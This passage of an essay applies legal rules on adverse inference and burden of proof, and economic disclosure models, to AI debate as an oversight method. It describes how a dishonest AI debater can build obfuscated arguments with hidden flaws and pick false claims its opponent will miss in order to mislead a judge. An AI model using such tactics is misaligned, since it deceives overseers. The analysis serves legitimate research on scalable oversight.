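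This presumption may have been the most accurate estimate available, even though it looks like a punishment. A goldsmith who had taken a cheap stone could have brought it to court and paid less. The jury could also only presume a stone that would fit the socket. The inference was unusually safe because the goldsmith's shop had certainly had the jewel, and only its quality was in doubt.

The *missing-witness rule* extends the idea to testimony. In *Graves v. United States* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court stated that if a party has it "peculiarly within his power" to produce witnesses who could explain an event and does not, courts presume that their testimony would have hurt him. But the Court would not apply this rule to the defendant's wife, because the law did not allow her to testify for or against her husband, so he had no power to call her. The Court added that a defendant need not anticipate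 and bring evidence about every fact the government might want to prove.

The UK Supreme Court's *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021) is a more recent example of a court refusing to draw the inference. Mr Efobi, a postman who was born in Nigeria and had qualifications in computing, made over 30 applications for management and IT jobs at Royal Mail. He got none of the jobs and claimed racial discrimination. Royal Mail called two managers who could explain its general recruitment process, but nobody who had rejected him. His lawyers argued that the employment tribunal should have drawn an adverse inference from the absence of those witnesses.

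Lord Leggatt, who gave the judgment, thought that lawyers had made the subject too technical and that it ought to be a matter of "ordinary rationality". A tribunal should first identify exactly what it is being asked to infer. It should then consider whether the absent witness was available, what he could reasonably be expected to know, what other evidence there was, and how much the point mattered to the case. Mr Efobi's lawyers wanted the tribunal to infer that the successful candidates were of a different race and that the recruiters knew his race. But Royal Mail received thousands of job applications, and the tribunal had found no reason to believe that anyone had looked at where Mr Efobi was born. Nobody could reasonably expect the company to call a recruiter as a witness in case he remembered something that helped Mr Efobi.

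The Court added that even if the tribunal had drawn both inferences, they would not have made out a case of discrimination. 33 Bedford Row's *Inference from failing to call a witness (Collatory Case)* describes a later English case, *Ahuja*, in which the judge similarly expected a party seeking an inference to explain why the other evidence justified it.

Arithmetic supports this caution. Suppose a warehouse company that skipped its inspections would fail to produce its log 80% of the time, while a company that carried them out would fail to produce it 10% of the time, perhaps because the log was lost. A missing log then multiplies the odds that the company skipped the inspections by eight. If the other evidence puts the probability of that at 50%, the missing log raises it to 89%, but if the other evidence puts it at 1%, the missing log raises it only to about 7%, which is far too low to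 decide the case.

*Efobi* also concerned a second way of dealing with private evidence, which is to shift the burden of proof. Under the Equality Act 2010, the claimant must first prove facts from which a tribunal could find discrimination if nobody offered another explanation. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. Lord Leggatt explained that the burden shifts because the employer holds the information about its own reasons. The employer's failure to explain can't help the claimant prove the initial facts. Once the claimant has proved them, however, an employer with no explanation loses, and the tribunal need not decide what the missing explanation would have been.

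### Refusing to testify

American law treats silence differently in criminal and civil cases. The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the Supreme Court held that jurors may not treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. *The Extraordinary Trajectory of Griffin* (2017) recounts that the Court saw this inference as a penalty for exercising a constitutional right.

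In a civil case, the judge or jury may draw an adverse inference from a party's silence. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), which arose from prison discipline. According to *Legal Consequences of Asserting the Fifth Amendment in Non-criminal Cases*, the decision could be read narrowly for that reason, but the Court relied on a general rule for civil actions, and *Baxter* has become the standard citation for it. The rule permits adverse inferences against parties who refuse to testify "in response to probative evidence offered against them". The Second Circuit's *Asherman v. Meachum* (1991) notes the further limit that silence alone must not be enough to support an adverse decision.

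The holding in *Baxter* covers only the parties to the case. ABA Antitrust (2021) finds this sensible because a party that invokes the Fifth Amendment is very likely to be withholding something relevant. It also says the Court recognised that the privilege makes accurate decisions less likely. *Griffin* therefore gives designers of AI debate little reason to avoid adverse inferences. It protects a right of the accused even though this makes decisions somewhat less accurate, and a debater has no obvious need for such a right. The rule that civil cases need evidence besides silence is more relevant to debate because it limits the damage when a silent party has nothing to hide.

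### The European Union's presumptions

Suppose the worker with the crushed hand sues the manufacturer of the packaging machine in an EU country. She would need to prove that the machine was defective, but the manufacturer would have the design files and test results. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) has rules for this situation. It covers software as well as machines, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026.

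Under Article 9 of the European Union's directive, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure from the manufacturer. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider the manufacturer's interest in protecting its trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. According to the preamble, the manufacturer may have to create new documents by compiling what it has. A manufacturer that needs evidence from the claimant to defend itself can request disclosure too.

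If the manufacturer does not disclose relevant evidence as required, Article 10(2) requires the court to presume that the machine was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, and the worker must still prove her injury and that the defect caused it, although other presumptions may help her prove causation. According to the preamble, the purpose is to give manufacturers an incentive to comply, so the EU used adverse inference to reinforce compulsory disclosure rather than replace it.

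Article 10(4) covers cases where the manufacturer has disclosed evidence but the claimant can't use it. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult for the claimant to prove and she has shown that they are likely. The preamble mentions a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She doesn't have to explain them, or show why the system's characteristics make proof so hard. This presumption doesn't depend on silence, since it can apply even if the manufacturer has handed over everything it has. It shifts part of the burden of proof to the manufacturer because the manufacturer understands the system better.

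Countries are adding their own details. Germany's new act lets courts order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities, but according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), a third party's failure to disclose does not create a presumption of defectiveness. This distinction is sensible, because a supplier's silence is weak evidence of whether its records would have hurt the manufacturer, and it would be unfair to penalise the manufacturer for it. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 provides for evidence disclosure and a rebuttable presumption of causation in claims by people harmed by AI systems. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes progress across the EU as uneven, with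 Spain still at an early stage.

### How silence unravels

Economists make the more ambitious argument that scepticism can bring out all the evidence without any order to disclose it. They call this result *unravelling*. Rappoport (2025) traces it to papers by Grossman and Hart in 1980 and by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981 in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*.

Suppose the warehouse company's log shows that it carried out 0, 4, 8 or 12 of its 12 monthly inspections, with each number equally likely. The judge has to estimate the number, and the company wants his estimate to be as high as possible. The company can show him the log or stay silent, but it can't alter it. Everyone knows the company has the log.

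If the company stayed silent whatever its log contained, the judge would estimate the average, 6 inspections. A company with 8 or 12 inspections would do better by showing its log. Once the judge realises this, he knows that a silent company has 0 or 4, and his estimate falls to 2. A company with 4 inspections then shows its log as well.

| Companies that stay silent | Judge's estimate after silence | Companies that would rather show the log |
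|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8 or 12 inspections | 6 | 8 and 12 |
| 0 or 4 inspections | 2 | 4 |
| 0 inspections | 0 | None |

The judge ends up with the right number in every case. A company with a blank log can stay silent, but he treats it as he would if he had seen the log.

The same argument works for any list of possible values. Suppose companies with different values stay silent. The judge's estimate is an average of those values, so it lies below the highest, and the company with the highest value would gain by disclosing. Therefore, only companies with one particular value can stay silent. That value must be the worst one, because otherwise a company with a worse log could stay silent and get a better estimate than it would by disclosing. This is the reasoning behind *Armory*, where the jury assumed the most expensive stone that would fit the socket.

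Drawing adverse inferences from silence works only if the judge knows that the party has the evidence and which decision the party favors. The party must be able to show the evidence without expense or other burden, and nobody must be able to fake it. The judge must also reason correctly about silence, which laboratory experiments have tested. In AI debate, the judge can easily tell which decision each debater favors because each debater argues for its own answer.

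### When a second party helps

If adverse inferences from silence lead a party to disclose everything, the judge doesn't need an opposing party. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when that information is verifiable. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If he isn't, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even remove his need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

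Opposed interests can help even a naive judge, who assumes that the pages he hasn't seen look like the ones he has. The company shows him the log for January, when it inspected the machine, and he concludes that it did so every month. If the worker also has the log, she can show him February to December. Any mistake he makes hurts one of the parties, who can correct it with the full log, so he doesn't have to wonder why anyone kept quiet.

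This is probably the best theoretical argument for AI debate when both debaters can see the same evidence. When only the company has the log, the worker has no evidence to correct the judge with. A sophisticated judge could still protect her by being suspicious of the missing months. But if the judge is naive, neither protection works and she needs discovery.

Milgrom and Roberts also found settings in which competition and sophisticated scepticism work only when combined. Relying on just one would be risky for a debate designer, since the weaker judge may not be sophisticated and the opponent may not have seen the evidence.

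### A party that may have nothing to show

The judge often can't tell whether a silent party has the evidence. The company may have lost its log in a flood, and Alice may not have tested the software. Economists usually study this with a model from Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988), in which a party with no evidence cannot prove that it has none.

Suppose a party has the evidence with probability p, and the value of the evidence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The party wants the judge to estimate a high value. Let x be the judge's estimate when the party stays silent. The party then shows evidence worth more than x and hides evidence worth less.

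The judge therefore faces two kinds of silent party. With probability 1 − p the party has no evidence, in which case the average value is ½. With probability px the party is hiding something worth less than x, with an average of x/2. His estimate must be the weighted average of these:

x = [(1 − p) × ½ + px × x/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

This rearranges to

px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

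x = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − p)

The quantity s equals both the probability that a party stays silent and the proportion of silent parties that have nothing to show.

| Probability p that the party has evidence | Value the judge assigns to silence | Proportion of silent parties with no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% |

At p = 0.5, the judge hardly marks down silence, since his estimate of 0.41 is close to the 0.5 he would assign if he knew nothing. A party can safely hide anything worth less than 0.41. At p = 0.99, unravelling is nearly complete, but the judge badly undervalues the case of the rare party with nothing to show, such as the company whose log was lost in the flood. The true value in such cases averages 0.5, and he puts it at 0.09. His estimates are still right on average over all silent parties.

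These numbers also help to explain why *Armory* and *Efobi* were decided differently. The goldsmith's shop had taken the stones, so p was close to 1. Royal Mail's recruiters were unlikely to remember looking at Mr Efobi's place of birth, so their absence from the tribunal meant very little.

Rappoport generalised this model to cases with many kinds of evidence. He proved that, in the equilibrium best for the judge, a judge who expects a party to have more evidence takes a less favourable view of anything that party shows, regardless of the judge's own preferences. Rappoport connects this result to the "CSI effect", citing a study by Shelton, Kim and Barak, who found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. These jurors presumably expected the prosecutor to have more to show.

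If each piece of evidence is either good or bad, a party will often show the good pieces and hide the bad ones. Alice can do this with her 40 tests. If she shows the judge 39 successes and he doesn't know how many tests she ran, he can't tell her apart from a debater that ran 39 tests and passed them all. If he knows she ran 40, he'll want to know what happened in the other one.

A designer could therefore get much of the benefit of disclosure by telling the judge how many tests a debater ran, and on what, without showing him or Bob the results. This makes p equal to 1 for each test on the list. Alice would have to show the missing result or let the judge assume that it was a failure. The list would be easy to produce and would not reveal the contents of a confidential file. Similarly, according to the EU directive's preamble, the presumption of defectiveness extends to products that lack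 legally required means of logging their operation. Otherwise, a manufacturer could avoid having damaging evidence by never recording it.

Rappoport also asked whether a judge gains by hearing from the party while it is still collecting evidence. He found that early reports never help if the evidence a party eventually holds reveals all the investigations that led to it. Otherwise, they can help some judges. If a debater's final exhibit does not show which searches the debater abandoned, asking for results as they arrive may be useful.

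### The price of showing evidence

Unravelling is also incomplete if disclosure is costly. Suppose every party has the evidence, its value is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and showing it costs c. A party just willing to disclose evidence worth v gets v − c from disclosing and v/2 from staying silent. These are equal at v = 2c. If c is 0.05, parties with evidence worth less than 0.1 stay silent.

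In a debate, disclosing evidence may use up a limited number of quoted characters or the judge's patience. A small burden of this kind does little harm when there is one piece of evidence, because debaters will withhold it only in the worst cases. But it could matter when an honest debater has thousands of pages of favourable results and room for three lines. A judge who held every omitted page against the debater would be punishing it for obeying the judge's own length limit.

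Adding a second debater can make this problem worse. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when hiding or falsifying information lowers a party's payoff, one party's openness encourages the others to reveal more, under some conditions. When showing verifiable evidence lowers a party's payoff, one party's openness can encourage the others to reveal less, and the judge can end up worse off with more parties. Debaters who must ration their quotes are closer to the second case, so a designer shouldn't assume that another debater will bring out more evidence.

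### Getting a debater to run the test

A disclosure rule can't make Alice run a test that might hurt her case. A sceptical judge might get her to run it by giving her no credit for an untested claim.

*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a party that secretly decides how much to learn before it reports to a judge. In one example, a claim has a 25% chance of being true. The party gets nothing if the judge ends up putting that chance below 40%, one point if he puts it between 40% and 80%, and three points if he puts it at 80% or above. The party can investigate in any way it likes without losing points. It can then stay silent or, if it found that the claim is at least 50% likely to be true, send a message that proves this.

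Suppose the claim is that a piece of software is safe, and its prior probability is 25%. The judge expects Alice to run a demanding test that leaves her 80% confident that the software is safe if it passes and certain that it is unsafe if it fails. The software would pass this test about 31% of the time (0.25/0.8). But the judge can't see which test she ran, and Alice would prefer an easier one that leaves her only 50% confident after a pass, because the software would pass it half the time and she could send the same message. The judge anticipates this and takes the message to show only a 50% chance that the software is safe.

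Alice's expected score is then 0.5, compared with about 0.94 if the judge could watch her run the demanding test. If she could also prove that the software was at least 90% likely to be safe, she would do so about 28% of the time and score three points each time, which would raise her average score to 0.83. A debater with a good case may therefore want stricter standards of proof, since they let it show that it didn't choose an easy test.

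Escudé found that the way to give the judge full information is to make only conclusive proof verifiable. The party then investigates until it knows the answer and reveals it. This result is attractive for debate, but it assumes that investigation takes no effort and can settle the question. Under this rule, a debater that can't reach certainty with reasonable effort would have no verifiable evidence to show, even if its claim were probably true. Escudé also found that if the party can't prove anything better than what the judge already believes, there is an equilibrium in which it learns and reveals nothing.

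### Evidence that a party can falsify

All of these arguments weaken if a party can fake its evidence. A company that can fill in twelve missing inspections the night before trial will produce its log, and the sceptical judge will see a perfect record and have no silence from which to draw an inference.

An opponent might not expose the forgery. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) examines a judge who hears from two parties with opposed interests, both of whom know the truth. Either can misreport it, but suffers a loss that grows with the size of the lie. In some equilibria the judge always decides as well as he would with full information, but these require him to believe, whenever he hears something unexpected, that one of the parties has deliberately harmed itself. With more sensible beliefs, there is essentially one equilibrium, in which the parties sometimes report truthfully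 and sometimes exaggerate, and the judge learns only part of the truth.

In a symmetric version, the judge follows whichever party makes the more extreme report. If the cost of lying rises more and more steeply with the size of the lie, the parties are more likely to tell big lies than small ones. This is discouraging for debate because it happens even though both parties know everything and one always wants to correct the other. The problem is that the judge can't check what they tell him.

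Certified quotes and tool logs that debaters can't edit prevent this kind of falsification. Scepticism therefore depends on some of the same software as compelled disclosure. A designer who relies on scepticism can skip the rules for requesting documents but still needs a way to mark evidence as authentic.

### What an opponent's silence is worth

A judge in AI debate has to interpret two kinds of silence. Alice may fail to show evidence for her claim, or Bob may fail to refute it. The formula for uncertain possession covers Alice's silence, but in most debates the judge also has to learn something from Bob's.

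Suppose that Alice makes a claim. If it is false, Bob would find and present a refutation with probability r. If it is true, no sound refutation exists, and assume for now that Bob presents none. Bob is silent with probability 1 when the claim is true and with probability 1 − r when it is false. By Bayes' rule, his silence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

1/(1 − r)

| Probability r that Bob would refute a false claim | Effect of his silence on the odds | Probability that the claim is true, starting from 50% |
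|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 times higher | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2 times higher | 67% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 times higher | 50.3% |

Bob's silence is strong evidence in the first row and almost worthless in the last, but it looks the same to the judge in both. To tell them apart, the judge needs to know r, and he can't learn it from the debate itself.

To refute a false claim, Bob must reach the evidence, find the flaw, and explain it in a way the judge can check. If he succeeds at each step 90% of the time, given success at the earlier ones, his chance r of refuting the claim is about 0.73, and his silence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3.7 instead of 10. If the claim concerns a test log that only Alice has, r may be zero. The judge should then ignore Bob's silence and ask why Alice hasn't shown the log.

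Bob will rarely be silent in the ordinary sense, because he loses if the judge accepts Alice's claim. He has every reason to object to something. The judge has to look for a refutation that holds up, and he will sometimes be fooled by one that doesn't. If Bob produces a convincing but unsound refutation of a true claim with probability f, the absence of any convincing refutation multiplies the odds by

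(1 − f)/(1 − r)

Suppose Bob has a convincing answer to a false claim with probability r and to a true claim with probability f, and stays silent when he has none. His silence then multiplies the judge's odds that the claim is true by (1 − f)/(1 − r). If r is 0.9 and f is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 5. If f equals r, the judge learns nothing from the silence, because Bob is as likely to have a convincing answer to a true claim as to a false one.

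More opponents could make silence more informative. If three opponents each have an independent 50% chance of refuting a false claim, silence from all three multiplies the odds that the claim is true by eight. But three copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent. If one copy has a blind spot, the others probably share it, and a judge who multiplies by eight will be far too confident.

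Designers could estimate r by planting claims they know to be false and counting how often the opponent refutes them. They could also measure f with claims they know to be true. Both numbers would be useful to a judge if the planted claims resemble the ones he will hear. But a dishonest debater chooses its own claims, and if it can predict what its opponent will miss, it will choose false claims for which r is close to zero.

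## The objection that some false claims leave nothing to disclose

A dishonest debater doesn't need to hide evidence if it can build an argument whose flaw nobody can find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that people playing the dishonest side could often do this in debates about physics problems, even after the researchers added structured rounds and cross-examination of a copy of a debater. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, so the argument had to contain a mistake, but neither knew where it was.

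Obfuscated arguments like these are the strongest reason to doubt that legal rules can fix AI debate. Discovery, sanctions and adverse inference deal with a party that has evidence and won't show it. In an obfuscated argument, both parties may have shown everything they have, and the judge still can't tell who is right.

### Building an argument around a hidden flaw

Alice has an answer to defend. She picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if her answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help her if the judge lets her assume it. She then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies her answer. If her answer is wrong, one of these steps is wrong too, but nobody knows which. She defends each step in the same way, then does the same for the new steps this produces.

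The recipe can be stated exactly in formal logic. Let F be the false claim, and let A be a statement with a 50% chance of being true. Alice claims "A" and "A ⇒ F" (A implies F). Logicians count A ⇒ F as false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of Alice's claims is false, and Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether A is true. Alice then supports each claim with two more, using new statements B and C that each have a 50% chance of being true.

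| If A is | and | the only false step is |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

Each row is equally likely, so Bob has one chance in four of objecting to the right step. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and each is 99.9% likely to be true. The debate about counting primes below a large number had the same structure, but Bob could count the primes in each half and pick the half Alice got wrong.

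### A number that both debaters know is not prime

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. The question is whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself. A quick computer test can show that a number has such factors without finding them. Bob, who is honest, reports that RSA-2048 fails this test for being prime. He supports this with a proof that the test is reliable, consisting of a lemma and an argument that the lemma implies the test is always right about such numbers.

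Alice claims that the number has no factors. In a slightly tidied version of the example, she relies on the fact that any number with factors has one no larger than its square root. She picks a value X below the square root and claims that there is no factor up to X, and none between X and the square root. She chooses X so that the smallest factor seems equally likely to lie on either side of X.

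Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't say which. If he could always tell, he could find a factor by halving the range about 1,024 times, and a widely used form of encryption relies on factoring being too hard. A factor exists and would be an ideal short refutation, since it has only about 300 digits and the judge could check it by division, but Bob can't compute it.

Bob can say only that Alice's argument has a flaw somewhere. Alice can say the same about Bob's proof, claiming that either the lemma or the step from it is wrong and that she doesn't know which. As the debaters expand their arguments, the judge keeps arriving at a small step that one side calls correct and the other calls correct with high probability. Any step the judge checks is always right in Bob's proof and almost always right in Alice's argument.

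Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 steps and one flaw, and the judge checks 100 steps at random. He will miss the flaw about 90% of the time. If he began by thinking the argument was equally likely to be honest or obfuscated, finding no flaw would raise his estimate that it is honest from 50% to only 53%.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. Bob might convince the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge could then take Alice's failure to find a mistake in Bob's proof seriously while ignoring Bob's failure to find one in hers. This requires Bob to show the judge that Alice would have found any mistake in his proof. He may know this from long experience but have no argument for it that the judge can follow.

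### Why honest arguments look the same

The physics arguments had no such giveaway, and Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to locate the flaws in the dishonest ones other than checking every step. The honest arguments were also long, and a mistake in any of many steps could have ruined them. In two examples, they had written out less than half of the honest argument and already had around 30 questions in each. At the final steps, the widest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of something to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

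Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. An honest debater may therefore have to build a long argument that looks nothing like her own reasoning, so a mismatch between the two doesn't prove dishonesty.

This also limits the theoretical results about debate. The NEXP result for cross-examination of a copy assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, Barnes and Christiano say the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. Each of these has a proof that is short enough for the debaters to write out in full and that an efficient checker, which may use random numbers, can verify.

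The evidence that obfuscated arguments would be common is weaker than the evidence that they are possible, because it comes from a small set of physics questions chosen to be tricky. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes has since written that the recipe may not work for every claim. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates about short stories, where a false claim usually conflicts with some line in the text. They point out, however, that their debaters could quote evidence and were answering a different kind of question.

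Still, the people in the physics debates found this strategy without being trained to. If it works, a debater that plays many thousands of games for reward would probably find it too.

### No document, no lie and no telling silence

Suppose the packaging machine that crushed the worker's hand failed because of a rare fault in its control software. The manufacturer divides the program into 1,024 parts and claims that each one works. It hands over the source code, every test result and all its engineers' emails. The worker's expert reads everything and is sure that the machine should not have moved, but neither she nor the manufacturer can find the fault.

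Discovery has already given the worker's expert the records that contain the fault, but nobody can recognise it. Questioning copies of the debater doesn't help either, because none of them can locate the flaw.

Compelled disclosure might still reveal what Alice believes. She has probably run the primality test on RSA-2048, and a log of the result would embarrass her. But Bob can run the test himself and show the judge the same result, so the log adds little to a dispute about whether the test is reliable. A note admitting that her conclusion was false would be more useful, but Alice has no need to write one.

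*Sanctions* for lying are hard to apply here. Alice sincerely thinks that each step is probably true, and she is right about nearly all of them. Her conclusion is a lie, but the judge can't punish it without knowing the answer. He could instead punish her severely whenever a random check finds a false step. If a check finds one once in 1,024 attempts, the penalty must be more than 1,023 times what she gains by winning to make the lie unprofitable. An honest debater who makes one mistake in a long argument would face the same penalty.

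*Adverse inference* fails for both kinds of silence. Alice has withheld nothing that the judge could hold against her. Bob has failed to refute her, but if he had only one chance in 1,024 of finding the flaw, then under the formula for an opponent's silence, his failure raises the odds that she is right by about 0.1%. His objection that there is a flaw somewhere doesn't help the judge, because a dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound argument.

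A *burden-of-proof* rule can still decide the case, because it applies even when nobody has undisclosed evidence. The EU's presumption for cases where the evidence is too complex for a claimant to use is one such rule.

### Which side should lose

Two simple rules are "unrefuted claims stand" and "unproved claims fail". They give different results only when the debate has not settled the matter.

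| Alice's claim | Judge who lets unrefuted claims stand | Judge who fails unproved claims |
|---|---|---|
| True, with support he can check | Accepts it correctly | Accepts it correctly |
| True, without such support | Accepts it correctly | Rejects it wrongly |
| False, with a refutation Bob can find | Rejects it correctly | Rejects it correctly |
| False, with no refutation Bob can find | Accepts it wrongly | Rejects it correctly |

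If most unsettled claims were true, letting them stand would produce fewer mistakes than rejecting them. But the proportion that are true depends on the rule for deciding them. If a debater wins whenever its opponent can't answer, it has a reason to look for false claims that are hard to refute, which moves more of its claims into the last row. Requiring proof gives it a reason to look for claims it can support instead.

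The first rule is also risky when refutations exist, because opponents miss them. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates their judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence from the story when it was needed. Most of these debaters had competitive debating experience, and all had the full text.

Michael and colleagues suggest the second rule as a fallback. In the worst case, they write, judges can decide a debate only when one side has given positive proof. Their judges report probabilities, so a judge who has seen no proof can stay near 50% instead of naming a winner. They acknowledge that the fallback is less powerful than the original proposal, in which a debater's inability to refute a claim could count as reliable evidence for it. They hope judges can move towards the more powerful rule as debaters improve and judges learn how skilled the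 debaters are.

That hope is reasonable for overlooked quotes, since better debaters should overlook fewer of them. It is much less persuasive for obfuscated arguments, because better debaters can also hide flaws more thoroughly.

The fallback of requiring positive proof also has a gap, because an obfuscated argument looks like such proof. It has premises and a conclusion, and nearly every step passes inspection. The judge therefore needs some way to reject such arguments without finding the flaw in them.

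### Letting Bob say that he doesn't know

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a game in which "there is a flaw, but I can't find it" can be a winning answer. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one and says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one the judge can decide. Alice gains points if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, as measured by the judge's verdict or by inconsistencies between Bob's estimates in successive rounds.

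Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again with ten more sub-claims, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice has to point to a mistake in Bob's probabilities, and errors this small gain her little, so she loses if neither debater can locate the flaw in her argument.

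Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob can win on average with computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice with a true claim can win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims' probabilities change the conclusion only slightly.

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but constructing it as the proof describes would require knowing the right answers. The bound on his computation also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion, so Alice must offer only a few at a time. The first version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

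The protocol also assumes that the debaters know the same things. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the guarantee would not hold if Alice were a stronger or very different model, because Bob has to know what Alice knows. The protocol therefore doesn't solve the problem of the missing maintenance log.

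Barnes made a different criticism there. Her original problem was to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is to avoid being fooled without losing too many true claims. She praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

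### Losing for being too delicate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a more direct rule. Alice loses if her conclusion depends too delicately on her sub-claims. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

Before they start, the parties agree on how answers to sub-claims combine into an answer to the main claim. In Li and colleagues' example, an AI agent has written a social science paper that makes a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The debate then runs as follows:

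1. Alice says whether the main claim is true.
2. She divides it into sub-claims, one for each paper, and answers each one. She loses if her answers don't combine to give the answer she stated.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to mistakes in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, ρ (the Greek letter rho), Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to that one, and they return to step 2.
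5. After d rounds, the judge decides the claim that remains. Alice wins if her answer to it matches his.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption. If there is no majority, she must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as support. If Bob picks one of the papers she counted at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of finding an error, even if he doesn't know which papers are bad. If he can make 11 random picks, he has about a 96% chance of catching a lie.

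Now suppose she says that 50 out of 99 papers support it. A single bad paper among the 50 would remove the majority, so one random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding the error. Bob would have to check 48 of the 50 to be at least 95% sure of catching it. Under the new rule, he can instead object that her claim is too sensitive, and she loses.

The same calculation gives the sensitivity for other majorities among 99 papers.

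| Papers Alice counts as support | Fewest that must be wrong if there is no majority | Sensitivity | Chance that one random pick finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. He chooses the weights to make their total as small as possible, subject to the condition

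Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion

The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight. With 66 supporting papers, a set that changes the conclusion must include at least 17 of them, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so those answers have a combined weight of at least 1. The total weight of all her answers is at most ρ, because otherwise she would already have lost. Bob's chance of picking a wrong answer is therefore at least 1/ρ.

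A claim that depends entirely on one document is not delicate in this sense. If the warehouse company's defence consists of a single log, the sensitivity is 1, because Bob knows exactly what to check. The problem arises with claims that need many things to be right at once.

Li and colleagues' result is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. It holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that Bob has a good response to each strategy Alice might adopt, and that response may be complicated to find.

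The guarantee against a false claim also holds however much Alice knows, because Bob's random choice finds a false sub-claim at the same rate even if she knows exactly where the flaw is. But the judge must be able to decide the final claim. If that claim concerns a file that only Alice has, he needs the file, although a disclosure order would have to cover only the item Bob picked.

Bob has so little to do in this game that he may not be needed. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single prover with no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, one version of this method requires that the result stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgments behind it are wrong, which is a special case of low sensitivity. Once an argument is robust enough for random checks, having an opponent seems to lose much of its benefit.

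### The price of going deeper

Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance in each round of following a false answer to another false answer. Over d rounds, his chance of catching Alice is at least

1/ρᵈ

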